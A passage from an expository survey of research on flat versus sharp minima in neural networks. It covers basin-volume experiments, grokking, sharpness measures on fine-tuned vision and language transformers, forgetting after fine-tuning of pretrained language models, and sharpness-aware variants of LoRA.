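| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 23.0% | 75.5% |

On the loss surface of the small training set, the networks trained on more data had much smaller basins, although they generalized far better. Fan and colleagues also added examples with wrong labels to 6,000 MNIST or 5,000 CIFAR-10 examples. The resulting networks still fitted the original examples, but they generalized worse and usually had smaller basins than networks trained without the wrong labels. Adding wrongly labelled examples equal to about 3% of the original training set was enough to shrink the basins noticeably.

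Greater sharpness can go with better generalization in one experiment and worse in the other because extra examples make a network draw finer distinctions, whether their labels are right or wrong. Smaller random changes to the weights are then presumably enough to disturb its predictions, even on the original examples. Basin volume can reflect how fine the distinctions are, but not whether they hold for new data, which depends on whether the labels are correct.

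Fan and colleagues conclude that a small training set has many sharp solutions that generalize badly and a few that generalize very well. Training rarely finds the good ones because they occupy little of the weight space. With n weights, a basin twice as wide in every direction has 2ⁿ times the volume, so a method that lands in basins in proportion to their volume would almost always land in the wider one. Adding data removes the wide basins, because their solutions don't fit the new examples. The solution trained on all the data has the largest basin of those compared, when all are measured on the full training set's loss surface.

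With the data held fixed, the usual trend returned, and SAM and small batches both led to larger basins and somewhat better test accuracy. As in the pooled comparisons of convolutional networks, the sign of the correlation depends on what differs between the networks. Augmentation resembles adding correctly labelled data, which may be another reason augmented networks look sharp when measured on the original images.

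The experiments with more data are a strong counterexample to the idea that the flattest solution on a given training set is the best one. They don't show that flattening is useless, because more data also gives the network information that the small training set lacks.

### What basin volume measures in high dimensions

Volume estimates are very sensitive to small differences in r because a network has so many weights. Fan and colleagues' fully connected MNIST network has about 235,000, so if r is 1% larger in one direction than in another, rⁿ is larger by a factor of about 10¹⁰¹⁶. The direction with the largest r therefore accounts for almost all of the average over 500 directions, and trying more directions almost always raises the estimate. A narrow basin can look large because one sampled direction happened to be unusually flat.

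Random directions can also miss differences in volume. Suppose one valley has a curvature of 1 in every direction, while another has a curvature of 1.99 in half of the directions and 0.01 in the other half. A random direction combines so many of these directions that its curvature is about 1 in both valleys, so the estimated volumes are similar. But the true volume of the second valley is larger by a factor of about 7 for every pair of weights, and for the MNIST network these factors multiply to a number with about 100,000 digits. In practice, the method measures something closer to average-case sharpness at a large radius than to volume.

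Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate also covers only the part of the basin that straight lines from the solution can reach without leaving the basin.

These problems affect the absolute volumes more than the main comparison. On MNIST, the small-data solutions were flatter than the full-data ones whether measured by the largest, average or smallest distance. The trends also held with a lower loss threshold and with 50 directions instead of 500. On a simpler task, separating the arms of a spiral, the volumes varied about as much between random seeds as between amounts of data, so the estimates are much less informative there.

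### Generalization that arrives late

In some tasks, a network fits its training data early but starts to generalize only much later, which is called grokking. Grokking is a useful test because the training loss barely changes while test accuracy rises. Fan and colleagues trained networks on arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Between 500 and 5,000 passes over the data, test accuracy rose greatly and the loss basins steadily shrank.

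*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) varied flatness and weight decay on the same kind of task. Weight decay triggered the change from memorizing to generalizing, but flatness alone did not. Adding SAM to weight decay made the change happen sooner, and a larger radius made it happen sooner still, up to the point where SAM could no longer keep the solution flat. On vision and language tasks, SAM also shortened the time to reach solutions that generalize. In these experiments, SAM seems to speed up generalization that something else has already made possible.

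Other evidence suggests that generalization requires some kind of flatness. Mason-Williams and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Han and colleagues prevented relative flatness from improving during training, which held back the change from memorizing to generalizing. This result is compatible with the finding that flatness alone is insufficient, but it is harder to reconcile with the shrinking basins, unless the last layer, where relative flatness is usually measured, can become flatter while the network as a whole becomes sharper. The intervention might also have interfered with learning in some other way.

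## Fine-tuned pretrained models

For a new task, people now usually take a network already trained on a large general dataset (pretraining) and continue training it on a smaller dataset for the task (fine-tuning). Most of the evidence on sharpness comes from small image classifiers trained from random weights, and it may not carry over to fine-tuned models.

### Four collections of transformers

Andriushchenko and colleagues made the broadest test. They measured adaptive sharpness, which scales each perturbation to the size of the weight, in four collections of transformers that other researchers had trained:

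- 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in a thousand classes. They differed in augmentation, weight decay, dropout and the learning rate of a final round of training, and their test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%.
- 54 similar transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet.
- 72 versions of CLIP, an image model that learned from pictures and their captions. One was the original model, and the other 71 had been through fine-tuning on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings.
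- 50 copies of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. These differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights of the classifier and the order of the training data.

To measure worst-case sharpness, Andriushchenko and colleagues used an optimizer to search for the most harmful change to the weights on batches of 256 training examples. Each weight could change by at most a small fraction of its own size, usually 0.2% or less. They repeated each measurement at three radii, with and without normalizing the logits to remove differences in confidence. The table shows the range of rank correlations (Kendall's τ) between sharpness and test error on ImageNet or MNLI. A positive value means that flatter models tended to have lower test error.

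| Models | Worst case, normalized | Worst case | Average case, normalized | Average case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet from scratch | −0.11 to 0.09 | −0.42 to −0.34 | 0.42 to 0.46 | −0.55 to 0.13 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet-21k | −0.49 to −0.45 | −0.13 to −0.10 | −0.25 to −0.11 | −0.11 to −0.02 |
| CLIP | −0.08 to 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.20 | −0.21 to −0.03 | 0.06 to 0.19 |
| BERT | −0.09 to 0.05 | −0.11 to 0.04 | −0.37 to 0.01 | −0.34 to 0.04 |

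With 50 to 72 models, a measure unrelated to test error would usually have a τ within about 0.1 of zero. Most of the values are in that range or clearly negative.

The exception is average-case sharpness with normalized logits, which had a moderate positive correlation, too large to be chance, for the models trained from scratch. For the models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which have the same architecture and test set, the correlation was slightly negative, so anyone who chose this measure for its success on the first collection would have been misled about the second.

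Worst-case sharpness with normalized logits split the models trained from scratch into two clusters, mostly according to whether they were trained with dropout and random skipping of layers. The clusters did not correspond to a difference in test error. The models pretrained on ImageNet-21k generalized better than those trained from scratch, yet their worst-case sharpness was considerably higher.

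Many of the ImageNet models had not fully fitted their training data, so the slope of the loss could have distorted the worst-case measure. This is unlikely to fully explain the lack of a positive correlation, because the vision transformers on CIFAR-10 showed none either, despite having almost no training error.

The BERT result on MNLI is weak evidence by itself because all 50 models were about equally accurate, so their ranking may be mostly noise. HANS is a better test because the models' error rates on one part of it ranged from about 45% to 95%. It consists of sentence pairs on which shallow cues, such as shared words, suggest the wrong answer. In the main comparison, which used worst-case sharpness at the smallest radius, no correlation on MNLI or HANS exceeded 0.04. With average-case sharpness, the correlations on HANS ranged from −0.58 to 0.24 and most were negative, so the sharper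 models tended to rely less on the misleading cues.

### Sharper models under distribution shift

Andriushchenko and colleagues found that flatter CLIP models tended to do worse on data that differ from the training data, contrary to a common expectation. The table shows the correlation between worst-case sharpness and test error at the middle radius.

| Test images | Normalized logits | Ordinary logits |
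|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet-V2 (new images of the same kind) | −0.10 | 0.08 |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and other renditions) | −0.39 | −0.51 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (sketches) | −0.28 | −0.18 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that classifiers find hard) | −0.41 | −0.58 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual settings) | −0.47 | −0.51 |

On the last four test sets, sharper models made fewer errors. Most other versions of the measure showed the same pattern, though average-case sharpness with normalized logits at the largest radius had correlations of 0.26 on ImageNet-R and 0.23 on ImageNet-A.

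Andriushchenko and colleagues suspect that the learning rate explains why sharper models are more robust here. CLIP learned its original features from a much larger dataset than ImageNet, and these features work well on unusual images. Fine-tuning with a small learning rate mostly preserves them, while a large learning rate changes them more. Small learning rates also lead to sharper solutions, so sharpness and robustness would rise together even if neither affected the other. Preserving the original features presumably matters less on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which fits the near-zero correlations there.

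This account is plausible, and CLIP models fine-tuned with smaller learning rates were indeed sharper. Comparing models with the same learning rate would test it, but the settings were random, so the collection has no clear groups to compare. The account also can't explain the negative correlations for BERT, since all the BERT models had the same learning rate.

### Rényi sharpness on the same models

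Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 56 ImageNet models and the 72 CLIP models with Rényi sharpness, their measure of how unevenly the curvature is spread. They report that it correlated strongly and consistently with generalization in both collections, while the other measures they tried did much worse.

This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because Andriushchenko and colleagues focus on test error, whereas Zhang and colleagues predict the gap between training and test loss. Subtracting the training error probably matters little, since Andriushchenko and colleagues also tried the gap in error for worst-case sharpness and the correlations barely changed. Using loss may matter more, because a gap in loss, unlike an error rate, depends on how confident a model is in its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also used only ordinary ImageNet images, so their results don't address the distribution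 shifts on which sharper CLIP models did better.

For CLIP, Rényi sharpness was computed for the last layer alone, where confidence has a direct effect. On a single example, the relative sizes of the last layer's curvatures depend only on the predicted probabilities. If a model with ten classes gives one class a probability of 50% and splits the rest evenly, the Rényi sharpness with α = 2 is −1.63. If it gives that class 99% instead, the Rényi sharpness rises to −1.11, so the more confident model looks sharper. The trace, however, falls from 0.72 to 0.02 if the features have length 1. Over a whole dataset, the effect on Rényi sharpness may be weaker because different examples curve the loss in different directions. Still, confident models tend to have larger generalization gaps in loss, so confidence could explain part of the correlation.

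Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues fits this explanation. They added augmentation and mixup to the settings they varied for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and, like Andriushchenko and colleagues, pooled all the networks. The Rényi sharpness of the last layer correlated with the gap in loss at 0.70, a clear success in a comparison where adaptive sharpness had failed to predict test error. But the trace correlated with the gap at −0.54 and the Fisher–Rao norm at −0.72. Both shrink when a classifier becomes very confident on its training data, so one would expect negative correlations if overconfidence caused much of the gap. Repeating the analysis with test error, or with normalized logits, would help separate the two explanations.

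As in their other experiments, Zhang and colleagues plotted the order α with the highest correlation. They found that 0.5 and 1.5 worked well across their tasks, so a new study could fix α at one of these values in advance.

### Bounds centred on the pretrained weights

PAC-Bayes theory suggests why sharpness alone might fail to predict how well a fine-tuned model generalizes, since the bound also depends on the distance from the centre of the prior. For fine-tuning, one can centre the prior on the pretrained weights, provided that the fine-tuning examples were not part of the pretraining data. The approximate limit on the gap is then the same as before,

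(3/2) · (trace(H) · D² / (4n))^(1/3),

but D is now the distance between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights, H is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, and n is the number of fine-tuning examples.

With a trace of 10 and 50,000 examples, shortening the distance from 20 to 2 lowers the limit from 0.41 to 0.09. Fine-tuning datasets are often small, though, and with 1,000 examples the limit at a distance of 2 is 0.32.

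Under the formula, a sharper model can also have the better guarantee. If a smaller learning rate doubles the trace but halves the distance, the bound drops from 0.09 to 0.07 for 50,000 examples. So theory doesn't imply that the flattest of several fine-tuned models should generalize best. This example resembles the learning-rate explanation of the CLIP results. But the bound covers only new examples from the same source as the fine-tuning data, and the negative correlations for CLIP appeared on other kinds of images.

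The quadratic approximation behind these numbers is even more doubtful for fine-tuning than for training from scratch. In the case with a distance of 2 and 50,000 examples, the best noise for a million weights has a total length of about 76, so a bound computed from the actual rise in loss could be much worse than 0.09.

### Forgetting after fine-tuning

Recent work on language models mostly uses sharpness to predict forgetting, the loss of abilities that a model had before fine-tuning. Researchers measure forgetting by comparing performance on the same kind of data before and after fine-tuning changes the weights. This differs from the generalization gap, which is the difference between how one set of weights performs on the training set and on new examples.

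Sharpness has a much more direct connection to forgetting, because it too measures how the loss changes when the weights move. Let w be the pretrained weights, Δ the change that fine-tuning makes, and H the Hessian of the pretraining loss L. If pretraining ended near a minimum,

L(w + Δ) − L(w) ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ = ½ · ‖Δ‖² · κ,

where κ is the curvature in the direction of Δ. The shifted-surface argument for flat minima uses a similar formula, but it has to assume that new data shift the loss surface sideways, whereas fine-tuning really does move the weights.

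In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether flatter pretrained models forget less. They pretrained language models with 20 to 150 million weights on 4 to 192 billion tokens, using either SAM or the standard optimizer AdamW. They then fine-tuned each model on code, mathematics, instructions or text about music, at many learning rates. A model can avoid forgetting by learning nothing, so they compared models that reached the same fine-tuning loss.

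SAM gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting at every model size and on all five datasets. The difference was clearest for a 60-million-weight model pretrained on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned on code, whose pretraining loss rose by about 0.5 with AdamW and 0.1 with SAM. The benefit was smallest for the instruction dataset, possibly because its text is closest to the pretraining data.

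Models pretrained with SAM had a similar or slightly higher loss before fine-tuning, so a better starting point does not explain why they forgot less. Watts and colleagues also considered whether SAM trains more slowly and so acts like early stopping. When they compared models with the same pretraining loss, SAM still led to less forgetting.

Quantization, which rounds weights to fewer bits, also changes them, and flatter models again tolerated the change better. For the 60-million-weight model trained on 24 billion tokens, rounding to 4 bits raised the loss by 0.14 with AdamW and 0.08 with SAM. With the longest training, SAM reduced the damage by a factor of two to three. Adding Gaussian noise to the weights gave similar results.

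Two simpler changes to pretraining also reduced forgetting. One was a higher peak learning rate, which helped even when it was high enough to make the pretrained model itself worse. The other was a shorter final phase, in which the learning rate decays. Pretraining loss was lowest when this phase took up 20% of training, but the best trade-off after fine-tuning came from 5%, the shortest tested. SAM, high learning rates and short decay phases work in different ways, so their similar effects make it more likely that flatness itself is responsible.

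### A billion-weight model

To limit the extra compute that SAM needs, Watts and colleagues also tried using it only at the end of pretraining. They took OLMo-2-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 50 billion, once with the original recipe and once with SAM. The two versions scored almost the same on a set of general benchmarks, 43.2 for the original recipe and 42.9 for SAM.

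The table shows how much less the benchmark score later fell for the SAM version. Watts and colleagues measured both drops from a score of 43.2, which slightly favours the original recipe.

| Change to the model | Reduction in the drop with SAM |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on MetaMath (mathematics) | 31% |
| Fine-tuning on StackMathQA (mathematics) | 22% |
| Fine-tuning on Tülu-3 (instructions) | 35% |
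| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | 40% |

The result for MusicPile, the music dataset, is unclear. Watts and colleagues describe the SAM model as more robust on all four fine-tuning datasets, but in their conclusion they report no improvement on this one. They also compare only one SAM run with one baseline, so the experiment doesn't show how much the reductions would vary between runs.

Watts and colleagues found that the 60-million-weight SAM models had lower curvature than the AdamW models along the direction in which fine-tuning on code had moved the weights. They attribute the SAM models' reduced forgetting to this lower curvature, not to shorter movements during fine-tuning. However, the quadratic formula usually overestimated the forgetting, and its error was largest for AdamW models with long pretraining, where forgetting was worst.

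These results do not show that flatness reduces the generalization gap. If a language model sees each text only once, its training loss is close to its loss on new text, so there is little gap to reduce. SAM did not improve the pretrained models themselves, and its benefit appeared only after a later step changed their weights.

### Learning rates and overtraining

Longer pretraining can make a language model worse after fine-tuning, even though it improves the model before fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues (2025) reported this effect and called it catastrophic overtraining. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace it to the learning rate and its effect on sharpness.

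Researchers fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights each on conversations with an assistant, using a range of learning rates. At the same fine-tuning loss, models trained with higher learning rates scored lower on six tests of general ability. Their internal features had also moved further from those of the pretrained model.

Rofin and colleagues explain this by looking at single training steps. As a step gets longer, the change in the features grows roughly in proportion, but each further increase in length lowers the fine-tuning loss by less. Suppose the loss along a step of length a is ½(1 − a)². A step of 0.2 lowers the loss by 0.18, so the model moves about 1.1 units for each unit of improvement. A step of 0.8 lowers the loss by 0.48, so the model moves about 1.7 units for each unit of improvement. Reaching the same loss with large steps therefore changes the features more.

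With the fine-tuning learning rate fixed, later pretraining checkpoints behaved as if the learning rate were higher. These checkpoints were also sharper. To estimate sharpness in such large models, Rofin and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the weights and measured the change in predictions with the KL divergence. This measure is close to average-case sharpness, and they checked it against the Hessian in a model with 14 million weights.

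The timing of the increase suggests that the learning rate matters more than the amount of training. Two of the models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3-3B, trained at a constant learning rate until a final decay phase. Their sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply once the decay began. In SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning with a high learning rate also jumped at that point. If the number of tokens were the cause, the rise would probably have been more gradual. Lowering the learning rate raises the stability limit on curvature, which allows sharper solutions.

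This is good evidence, but it comes from models that other groups had already trained. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't strictly claim that the decay causes the increase in sharpness. Watts and colleagues partly address this limitation with controlled pretraining runs, in which shorter decay phases led to less forgetting.

Sharper language models forgot more, while sharper CLIP models did better on unusual images, but the two sets of experiments measure sharpness at different stages. The language-model experiments measure the sharpness of the pretrained model before fine-tuning. A low learning rate late in pretraining raises this sharpness, and fine-tuning then does more damage. The CLIP experiments measure the sharpness of the final model on the fine-tuning data, which a low learning rate during fine-tuning raises while also preserving the original features. Both results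 are therefore compatible with the same view of learning rates, and the sign of the correlation depends on which learning rate varies.

The overtraining study provides little evidence about generalization from the fine-tuning data, because Rofin and colleagues deliberately compared models by their loss on the fine-tuning examples and did not measure performance on new conversations. They mention two studies, from 2024 and 2026, in which sharper language models did worse on both the new task and other tasks after fine-tuning.

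### Seeking flatness during fine-tuning

One can also look for flat solutions during fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet, on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. Over five runs, the average test accuracy was 88.27% with SGD and 89.38% with SAM, so SAM made about 9% fewer errors. Their variant, which targets uneven curvature, reached 89.58%. As when they trained models from scratch, SAM used about twice as much computation as SGD.

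For large language models, people often fine-tune only a small addition to the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns two thin matrices B and A, so that the layer uses

W₀ + s · BA,

where s is a fixed scale. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and a rank of 8, this means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

Applying SAM separately to B and A causes a problem that resembles the rescaling objection. Doubling B and halving A leaves the layer unchanged, but it changes how much a perturbation of a given size in either matrix affects the output. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *EFlat-LoRA*, therefore define the perturbation on the full weight matrix. Their method has three steps:

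1. Estimate the gradient for the full matrix from the gradients for B and A.
2. Use it to find SAM's uphill perturbation E of the full matrix.
3. Convert E into a change in B alone, (1/s) · EA⁺, where A⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of A.

A faster version reuses a running average of earlier perturbations, so that each update needs only one gradient, as in ordinary LoRA.

The conversion in the third step is approximate because changing B alters the layer by EA⁺A, which keeps only the part of E in the row space of A. With a rank of 8, that space has at most 8 dimensions out of 1,000. The method therefore perturbs the layer only in directions that the current A allows, and the fine-tuned model could still be sharp in the many other directions.

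Deng and colleagues report that the faster version, tested with the language model RoBERTa-large, beat ordinary LoRA by 1.0% and full fine-tuning by 0.5% on average on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. With Qwen-VL-Chat, which handles both images and text, the gains were 1.5% on science questions and 1.0% on questions about photographs taken by blind people.

They conclude that sharpness and generalization are closely related in LoRA. The accuracy gains are useful but, as with SAM in general, they are weak evidence that flatness causes them. Comparing the method with random perturbations of B of the same size would show whether the uphill direction matters. Testing whether flatness explains the gains would also require measuring the sharpness of the full model and the generalization gap at the same training loss.
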